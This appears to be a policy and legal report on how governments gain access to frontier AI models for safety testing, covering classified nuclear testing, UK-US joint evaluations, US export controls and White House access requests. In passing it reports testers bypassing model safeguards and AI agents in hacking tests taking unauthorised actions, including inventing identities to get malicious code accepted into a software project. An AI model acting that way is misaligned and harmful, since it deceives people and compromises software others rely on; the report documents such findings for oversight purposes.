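A tester who gets a dangerous nuclear answer from a model cannot simply show it to the engineers who would have to fix the problem. Most of those engineers have no clearance, and many are not American. Some developers sell to defence and intelligence agencies and have cleared staff, but those employees cannot repeat a classified finding to uncleared colleagues.

The NNSA got round this with Anthropic by writing a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company's team could receive. The list, which followed a year of NNSA staff attacking Claude in a secure environment, distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, which it tested on hundreds of artificial prompts to avoid handing over users' conversations. NNSA staff checked the labels,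 and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct, so almost three-quarters of the prompts must have been about weapons. Nearly all real conversations are harmless, so the test gave little information about false alarms. When Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic, it flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A further step that reviewed flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. Anthropic's engineers could thus improve the product without learning the secrets behind the list, but they had to trust the NNSA that the list covered the right things.

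A company can also receive classified information directly if it has its own clearance. An industrial annex to the 1961 agreement, which the UK government dates to 1984 in a later treaty, covers government contracts and other approved arrangements. Under the terms that Privacy International quotes, Britain may send classified material directly to an American-owned firm in the UK if the firm has a reciprocal clearance and British policy allows the release. Google DeepMind's British company meets the ownership condition, but Google has not announced any such arrangement for testing. Material for a developer with no British company would normally have to go through the US government.

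### The April 2024 memorandum and the first joint tests

The agreement between the two testing institutes is much weaker than these treaties. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed it on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes planned to develop common testing methods, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so classification rules and each institute's confidentiality terms with developers still applied. Donelan told MPs that the institutes were already aligning their methods, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The memorandum gave AISI no right to any model, so AISI could not invoke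 it in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked developers to hold new models back.

The institutes soon went further than they had promised and tested two models before release. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and also OpenAI's o1, which launched that December. CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute, or US AISI. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and interpretations and gave each company their findings before launch. The table combines results from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

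| Test | Material | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 hacking challenges | Public | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| AISI: "apprentice"-level hacking challenges | Public and private | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| CAISI: improving a machine-learning model | Public | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| AISI: software engineering | Private | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| AISI: general reasoning | Private | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

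Small differences in these scores mean little. In CAISI's hacking test, Claude solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. Results also changed between the two exercises. Claude scored 57% on the machine-learning task in the first exercise, but in the second, no comparison model, including Claude, scored above 49%. The institutes may have changed the tasks or the software around the models, or the scores may vary a lot from run to run. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using tools, which probably lowered its scores.

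US AISI and UK AISI (2024) cautioned that they had only a short time with Claude and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. Both institutes could usually get past the safeguards on the version they tested.

CAISI's published tests used public benchmarks. Its biology test drew on LAB-Bench, which consists of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts on every kind of question except reading tables, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. In the o1 exercise, CAISI had help from specialists at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, and the Department of Homeland Security. Experts with security clearances can improve an unclassified test by identifying what matters, without including secrets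 in the questions.

AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model and gave no reason. It may have used classified information, or it may have thought the results were hazardous. Some of its other tasks were private, but private tasks are not necessarily classified.

The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 was also joint work, as were the 2025 safeguard tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Whittaker in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Testers need few state secrets to check whether a filter blocks material the company has already forbidden, but they may need them to judge whether the company has forbidden the right things.

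### Classified testing

Other parts of the US government took on the classified work. In an October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, the White House (2024) told the NSA to build a capability for classified tests of hacking ability. It told the Energy Department to build a capability for classified and unclassified tests of nuclear risks, including tests that use Restricted Data. The department was to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it at the right classification level, and to test both the original model and versions modified to perform better. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), CAISI was responsible for unclassified testing, but it would also receive the other agencies' results and tell developers about serious risks.

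AISI's partner in the joint tests did not run the nuclear tests. To get those results, Britain would probably have to ask through the defence officials who operate the Mutual Defence Agreement. AISI can also get classified help at home. Ministers told Parliament in February 2025 that AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

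President Biden left office before any of the memorandum's deadlines for classified testing, and the Trump administration has published little about what followed. When NIST announced CAISI's May 2026 agreements, which cover classified testing, it said that experts from across the government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST gave no results from any classified test and did not mention British participation. The NNSA's work with Anthropic remains the best-documented case. Anthropic has published the classifier's scores but not what the NNSA found in Claude.

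### What other countries can join

A government needs no treaty on secrets to join a test that uses public questions and an open-weight model, so Japan or Canada could take part in one. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran such a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. Their aim was to learn how to run a test jointly, and NIST acknowledged that some of the benchmarks were too easy for current models. To join an unclassified test of an unreleased model, a country would need the developer's consent and might need to accept the confidentiality terms that the other institutes had signed.

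Canada starts with an advantage in classified work because it belongs to the Five Eyes alliance with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, whose members share signals intelligence by default. According to records published by the U.S. State Department, Britain and the United States agreed in 1950 to seek each other's consent before giving classified information to third nations, but let Britain and Canada exchange some military information freely. That exception concerned Cold War defence and would not necessarily let AISI send Canada an American finding about a chatbot.

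Japan is outside the Five Eyes but has agreements with the US and the UK on protecting classified information. A Japanese law that took effect in 2025 extends security clearances to economic secrets, including for company employees, which removes one practical obstacle to sharing. These protection agreements are common, however. For example, the UK government (2026) has published one with Hungary. They control how a government treats the secrets it receives, but the sender still decides whether to share them.

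Nuclear information is the hardest to obtain. Even Australia, one of Washington's closest allies, needed a separate treaty with Britain and the United States to receive information about nuclear submarine propulsion. Under the text published by the UK government (2024), each government must decide that sharing would not pose an unreasonable risk to its own security. Neither Japan nor Canada has an agreement as broad as Britain's Mutual Defence Agreement, so if the United States used its weapons secrets to test a model, it could normally give those countries only a conclusion that left the secrets out.

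## US export controls on model weights and model access

Secrecy laws protect only classified information, and most of what a developer would show a foreign tester is unclassified. The US government can restrict that material through export law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls what Americans send abroad, mainly "dual-use" items with both civilian and military applications. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. The duties fall mainly on the exporter, so an American developer that wants to show its model to a British tester may need the US government's permission.

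### Items, licences and letters

The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Technology can be a blueprint, a data file or an engineer's spoken explanation. The rules still apply to an American item after it leaves the country. If AISI received controlled software in London, it might need an American licence to send it to Japan's institute (a "re-export") or to give it to another organisation in Britain (an "in-country transfer").

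Most exports need no licence. BIS gives each item on its list of sensitive items a classification number, and whether an item needs a licence depends mainly on that number and the destination country. An unlisted item can normally be exported without a licence unless it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted organisation, or is meant for one of a few forbidden uses, such as making chemical weapons. BIS dropped many of its remaining licence requirements for Britain and Australia in April 2024, so exports to Britain face fewer requirements than exports to most countries. A company that deliberately exports without a required licence faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to 20 years.

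An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer in San Francisco who explains a controlled process to a French colleague has, in law, exported it to France. Foreign persons include foreign governments and their agencies but not lawful permanent residents of the United States.

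BIS usually extends its controls by publishing a new rule. It can act much faster against one company by confidentially notifying it, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a named export. In August 2022 the government used this method to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without permission. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026).

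### The control on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, including caps on the number that many countries could buy. It also created the first export control on model weights, classified as 4E091. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which few if any released models had then reached. BIS left out open-weight models because the regulations do not apply to published material. Developers would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to most of the world, but the rule was more lenient towards recipients in close allies, including Britain.

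Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Lawyers describe the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) likewise describes 4E091 as a category that BIS does not enforce.

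The difference matters little to a developer. With no working control on weights, an American company could ordinarily have sent them to a British government laboratory without a licence. Testers lacked the weights of closed models because developers did not want to share them.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to selected customers, according to the National Law Review (2026). On 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He forbade it to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's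 own foreign employees in the United States.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which officials considered grave and Anthropic considered minor.

Lutnick had not restricted Americans' access, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It added that applying the directive's standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

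In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), signed on 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked what that standard was. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, including open-weight ones that anyone could download, and whether officials had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before imposing the restriction. Finally, they asked who could lift the restriction and by what criteria.

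On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 alone, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic described the approved recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

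Four days later, on 30 June, the government withdrew the controls. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the company's announcement. Fable 5 would return gradually, and Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to US organisations. The company would "coordinate with the government" before extending access to more American and foreign partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair security flaws. S&P Global called the reversal partial. It is unclear whether the law still stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to a foreign partner, or whether the company had only promised to consult the government first.

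Little is public about what else the company conceded. In his June letter, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he did not explain it. Teiss' *Anthropic reversal signals AI security balancing act* reports that the company agreed to additional safeguards and closer work with the government. Anthropic therefore regained its market partly by accepting a continuing government role in its releases, although the original order concerned only two models and a single alleged flaw.

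### What happened to AISI

AISI had worked on both Mythos and Fable before the order. Anthropic named it among the outside bodies that, together with the company's staff, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before release, according to UK Parliament.

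The minister was describing the period before release. As a foreign government body, AISI fell within Lutnick's order, and Anthropic had in any case turned the models off for all customers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that AISI lost access while it was still evaluating the models. Neither AISI nor the government appears to have confirmed this, and nobody seems to have published the date access resumed. The report is plausible, because a special arrangement for AISI would have required an American licence and no one has mentioned such a licence.

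Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, reported on 15 June that Downing Street was lobbying the White House for an exemption. The concessions of 26 June went to American organisations instead. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

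Other middle powers faced the same problem. In reply to a parliamentary question about the order, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, said that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to frontier AI. It planned to use several providers so that losing one would matter less. Using several providers helps a government keep its services running, but a testing body that needs to examine a particular model cannot substitute another company's model.

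### The two authorities Commerce cited

Lutnick relied on a section of the 2018 Act and a section of the regulations. The Act tells Commerce to control emerging technologies essential to national security and allows temporary controls, such as informing a particular person that a licence is required. The June letter fits that example well. But Congress also provided for consultation between agencies and public notice, and the four members of Congress asked how Commerce could skip those steps. Kessler told the House committee that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks and that the technical assessment was the job of CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department.

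The regulation, section 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that concern, but it found no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person. Lutnick did not explain why keeping a model from Chinese spies required keeping it from a Canadian programmer or a British civil servant. Commerce might answer that a spy could use a Canadian's account, but a spy could also use an American's.

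### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Neither authority would matter if Anthropic exported nothing by answering a prompt. A user in London receives only text, not the model's weights, source code or design. A deemed export requires the company to "release" technology or source code to a foreign person, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. "Potential access" is not a release either, because it does not reveal the technology.

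In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies built their businesses on that advice, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in late June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. An agency can change its position, but it normally has to acknowledge and explain the change, and Lutnick neither acknowledged nor explained one.

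Congress seems to have shared the old view. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items covered by the regulations. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips that they cannot legally buy. Mayer Brown, which described the bill as still pending at the end of June, reads it as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is useful but not conclusive evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt, and American judges give little weight to a later Congress's view of what an earlier one meant.

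Commerce could reply that a foreign user can extract the technology from a model's answers through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. Harvard Law Review finds a weakness in this argument by comparing it with how the regulations treat ordinary software. The regulations exclude runnable programs from the definition of a deemed export, even though an engineer can work backwards from such a program to something like its source code. It would be odd to treat access to a model more strictly, since the user does not even receive the program.

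The government's better argument does not depend on users reconstructing the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a model's answer can be technology, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Since 2022 BIS has controlled certain tools for breaking into computers, along with information for making them. If a model supplies the missing part of such a tool to a customer in Moscow, the company has released that information to a foreign person. If the model's safeguards are unreliable, the company cannot know in advance which answers will be dangerous, so officials could argue that only a ban on all foreign access would prevent illegal exports.

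This argument depends on Fable's safeguards being unreliable, which Anthropic disputed. It also doesn't match Lutnick's order, which required a licence for the two models rather than for particular answers, and did not name any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. Most users wanted help with ordinary work, so the ban covered many answers that nobody would call weapons technology. A court might have accepted a narrower order, such as one that barred Anthropic from supplying attack code to users in named countries, but it would have had more trouble with an order covering every answer to every foreigner.

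The US government has other options if this reading fails. BIS could add powerful models to its control list, and Mayer Brown suggests it could use a holding category on the list for them. The government could also use economic sanctions, as the Treasury already does to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the emergency powers act that authorizes most sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", and a company could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify. Under either approach, a published rule would at least let a British testing body anticipate the restriction and ask for an exemption.

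### Legion LegalTech v United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, although it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC, asking a judge to set the order aside. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

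Legion LegalTech argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. This argument was less promising than the challenge to the order's scope, because the protection for such materials comes from the emergency powers act, which Commerce had not cited.

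Legion also faced a procedural difficulty, because Congress excluded decisions under the 2018 export law from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Businesses usually challenge federal agencies under that act, which lets a judge strike down a decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained. Without that review, Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had acted wholly outside its powers or breached the Constitution, and judges rarely find either in a national security case. The secrecy of "is informed" letters also makes challenges harder, since outsiders may not know an order exists.

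The case ended without a ruling on any of these questions. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a 31 July notice from Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane, refers to the case's dismissal after the government let international access resume. It cites a Law360 headline reporting that the company had dropped the suit. BIS withdrew its order before a judge could rule on its legality, but has not given up the power it claimed. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS could still restrict a model's spread if its developer stayed outside the voluntary scheme in the June 2026 executive order.

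### A British tester in London and San Francisco

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical American developer, agrees to let AISI test an unreleased model. AISI assigns the work to a researcher who is a British citizen without US permanent residence.

Under BIS's published advice, Alder needs no licence if she sends prompts from London, because its software and weights stay in America. On the government's best argument, some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, particularly if she is testing whether it can write attack code. Even then, Alder might well not need a licence, because US export rules treat Britain favourably. The controls on hacking tools also exclude information exchanged to report and repair a security flaw.

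A letter like the one Anthropic received would change this immediately. Alder would need a licence before its model answered her, and the good reputation of British testers would be irrelevant. Alder's lawyers might think the letter invalid, but ignoring it would mean risking prosecution to help a foreign government with an unpaid test, so Alder would almost certainly cut her off. She could not get round the order by using a cloud company or a software tool that passes her prompts to Alder, since the National Law Review warns that indirect use of a restricted model can also be an export.

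If Alder sends her the weights, the argument over prompts no longer applies. Access to weights is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review, and Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law. Alder could still send them without a licence under the ordinary rules, because BIS is not enforcing its control on weights and Britain is not a restricted destination. If the government sent Alder an "is informed" letter naming the model, Alder would have to apply for a licence, and its case against the letter would be much weaker than Anthropic's was over prompts.

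American export rules would also apply to the weights after they reached London. AISI hires researchers from many countries, and letting an Indian or Chinese researcher examine the weights could count as a re-export to that person's country. The regulations excuse many such cases when the employer has screened its staff, but AISI would have to check whether its own cases qualified. Sending a copy to Canada's institute would also be a re-export. The United States could not send officials to London to seize or delete the weights, since that would be enforcement on British territory. It could, however, punish Alder for an unlicensed export and refuse AISI future licences. The British government relies on American cooperation, so it would be unlikely to keep a copy against Washington's wishes.

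She could instead travel to Alder's office in San Francisco. Anything Alder releases to her there is a deemed export to Britain, including what an engineer tells her about the training method. Britain's favourable treatment also applies here, so Alder would rarely need a licence. Working on site might reduce the legal risk, because Alder could let her run experiments on the model's internal activity without giving her a copy of the weights. Under BIS's 2016 explanation, her theoretical access to the weights would not count as a release.

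Travelling to the United States would not protect a foreign AISI employee from an order like the June one, which applied to foreign nationals on American soil. When Lutnick relaxed that order, he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of approved organisations, but a visiting AISI employee belongs to neither group. Sending an American colleague instead would not fully solve the problem, because AISI is itself a foreign person under the regulations and the colleague would be there to report back to it.

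Alder could apply for a licence in any of these situations. The regulations allow the departments up to 90 days to settle a disagreement over an application. Neither the regulations nor Lutnick's letters set out when BIS would approve a foreign government's safety test. Even AISI's most thorough testing takes only several weeks, so Alder could have its model on sale before testing was allowed to start.

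## The US request to review models before British testers see them

In September 2026, according to Politico, a White House office kept new models from AISI by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to wait until American officials had reviewed them. The government reportedly did not send an export letter or require a licence. Three months earlier, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to powerful models.

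### The June order and OpenAI's staged release

The scheme comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. It applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA picks out using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer may ask officials whether its model qualifies. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Trump gave his officials 60 days to work out the details.

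Section 3(c) of the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press notes that both the signed order and a draft shelved in May excluded such a system. Lawyers still doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray (2026) described it as "voluntary in form", and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use its early access to impose "soft mandates".

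Trump did not mention foreign governments in the order. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, the order envisages American officials seeing a model up to 30 days before AISI does. But it is unclear whether a developer that lends AISI a model for a test has released it. The detailed framework might settle this, but according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website, the government has refused to publish it and only the participating companies know its contents.

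Officials soon asked for more than early access. On 25 June, thirteen days after the export letter to Anthropic, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios relied on an unnamed source, who explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was not the company's "preferred long term model", but he went along with it and hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

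OpenAI said in June that it would limit new models to trusted partners to comply with government requests, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. By July, two people told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their strongest hacking models. A White House official responded that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was voluntary.

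### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1

In April, before the US request, AISI tested Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos. According to The Next Web, it was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked to Anthropic about the model but could not test it, according to The Decoder. AISI also had access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June.

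Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, saying that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute. AISI could still open an account to use Fable 5.1, which shares the same underlying model, but that version blocks much of the hacking and biology work that AISI would most want to examine.

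Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision and may have had its own reasons. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) that AISI had recently reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during hacking tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the companies' safeguards. Anthropic afterwards paused some outside hacking evaluations. These events might explain some caution towards AISI, but not why American organisations received the model and no foreign ones did.

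MPs were already unhappy with AISI. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter of 7 September that members had been asking to meet the institute since July (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne, 2026). De Zoete wrote to Byrne that month and acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to Mint, he wrote that AISI could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which is a more modest claim than being able to test all of them.

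### The reports of a request

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. All three sources spoke anonymously.

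Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that neither company would comment and that the White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg. The British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

It is unclear when the White House made the request. If it came before 1 September, it could explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote that Anthropic "appears" to have agreed to it. If the request came later, Anthropic had already held the model back, either unprompted or after a separate conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to ITPro. It is not known whether AISI saw any of those before release.

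### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister, for the reversal. Butcher also writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but Politico, Reuters and Bloomberg all describe a request.

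Narayan confirmed part of this the next day, when he announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express, he was confident that testing could continue "as a consequence of the conversations we've had", but ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. The Gemini test is weak evidence that the White House had changed its mind, because Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models, so it is unclear whether AISI has now received Mythos 5.1.

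Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted 17 days before AISI regained access, the same as the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The interruption may have been longer, since AISI already lacked access to Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

Later that month the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is nearly twice AISI's annual budget, and a stronger AISI has more to offer developers. But Britain cannot use the money to buy a model that an American company has agreed to hold back.

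The US government has since focused on the companies' own controls. On 3 December its AI task force met firms that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the firms' commitments and deadlines, such as hiring an external auditor by the end of December. None of the listed commitments concerns foreign governments' testers.

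### The reasons on each side

The senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners. This is a serious reason when a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because American agencies and utilities that use it first can repair their systems before anyone else learns what it can do. The time needed for repairs might also explain why the restriction on Mythos 5.1 continued after American organisations had the model.

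It is a weaker reason for excluding AISI in particular. A few vetted civil servants using a model on the developer's servers are unlikely to attack American hospitals, and AISI might find a flaw in the safeguards before a criminal exploits it. But AISI's own tests produced unauthorised attacks, so officials could reasonably worry about what an agent might do during an evaluation abroad. They could have addressed this by requiring the tests to run offline instead of delaying them.

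The official gave Politico a second reason, unrelated to security flaws: "because they're American companies". Officials in London had already told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift in the American AI industry. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. In July, a South Korean official had told MLex that US influence over the release of models like Mythos was causing unease among the leading national institutes.

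British ministers kept to talking about shared risks, and a spokesperson said that "no country can tackle them alone". The stated American reason for reviewing models first works against Britain, because British hospitals and banks run much of the same software. Governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites depend on. A country that gets a new model later has less time to prepare for that kind of discovery.

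The US government could have wanted both to protect American networks and to keep a valuable technology under its control. The published evidence doesn't show which aim mattered more.

### What the request could force

No one has identified a legal basis that would make the request binding. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director to advise the president and coordinate federal agencies, and the office cannot license exports or fine a company. An executive order directs the government's own staff and binds a private firm only where a statute gives the president that power. The president claimed no such power over releases in the June order, and even the order's voluntary scheme covers a head start of at most 30 days. American officials need no legal authority to ask a developer not to provide a model, just as AISI needs none to ask anyone for one.

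A company could have refused without breaking any law, but at considerable risk. Lutnick had shown in June that he could cut off all of a developer's foreign customers in an evening, and Kessler had told Congress that his bureau could still restrict a developer that stayed outside the voluntary scheme. Anthropic also wanted the government to agree to a wider release of Mythos 5.1. If CNBC's sources were right about the partner lists, officials could delay that release without giving a formal reason. After June, officials had little need to threaten either company, and nobody has reported that they did so in September.

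The companies lost little by agreeing. They gave up some free expert testing and probably some goodwill in London. Britain could not penalise them, because its memoranda with both are not legally binding.

An informal request is also hard to challenge in court. There is no published decision for a judge to set aside, and Trump stated in the June order that it gives nobody rights against the government. American courts can intervene when officials use threats to evade constitutional limits. In *National Rifle Association v Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the gun lobby group pursue its claim that a New York regulator had violated its free speech rights by pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. A developer would need evidence of a similar threat, and would have to persuade a judge that giving a foreign government access to a model is a form of speech. AISI would struggle to bring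 the case, since it had no right to the models.

### Whether Astra fits the stated policy

The official told Politico that holding models for American review "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, only weeks before Politico's report.

Both statements can be true if the policy concerns the order of testing. American officials could have examined Astra first and then let OpenAI give it to AISI before launch. The handling of Mythos 5 gives some support to this reading. After a US government review, Anthropic limited the model to selected American organisations, yet AISI was able to test it. On this reading, Mythos 5.1 was unusual because AISI did not get to test it before launch.

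The official may instead have made a recent decision sound like a settled rule. Axios described the GPT-5.6 request as the first time the government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch, so the policy is very unlikely to predate the summer. The official's "every" also looks too broad. According to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, people familiar with a White House meeting said in August that the government planned to review only closed models. The June order covers only models that the NSA designates.

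The dates when AISI and CAISI (or another American agency) received Astra would show which explanation is right, but neither government has published them.

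## The EU AI Office's binding powers over general-purpose models

Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026 without breaking any British rule, but in the European Union a developer that refuses a formal demand for access risks a large fine. The legal basis for such a demand is the AI Act, a regulation that the EU adopted in June 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Some articles give powers to the Commission and others to the AI Office, but the difference rarely matters because the Act treats the AI Office as part of the Commission.

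### Which developers and models the Act covers

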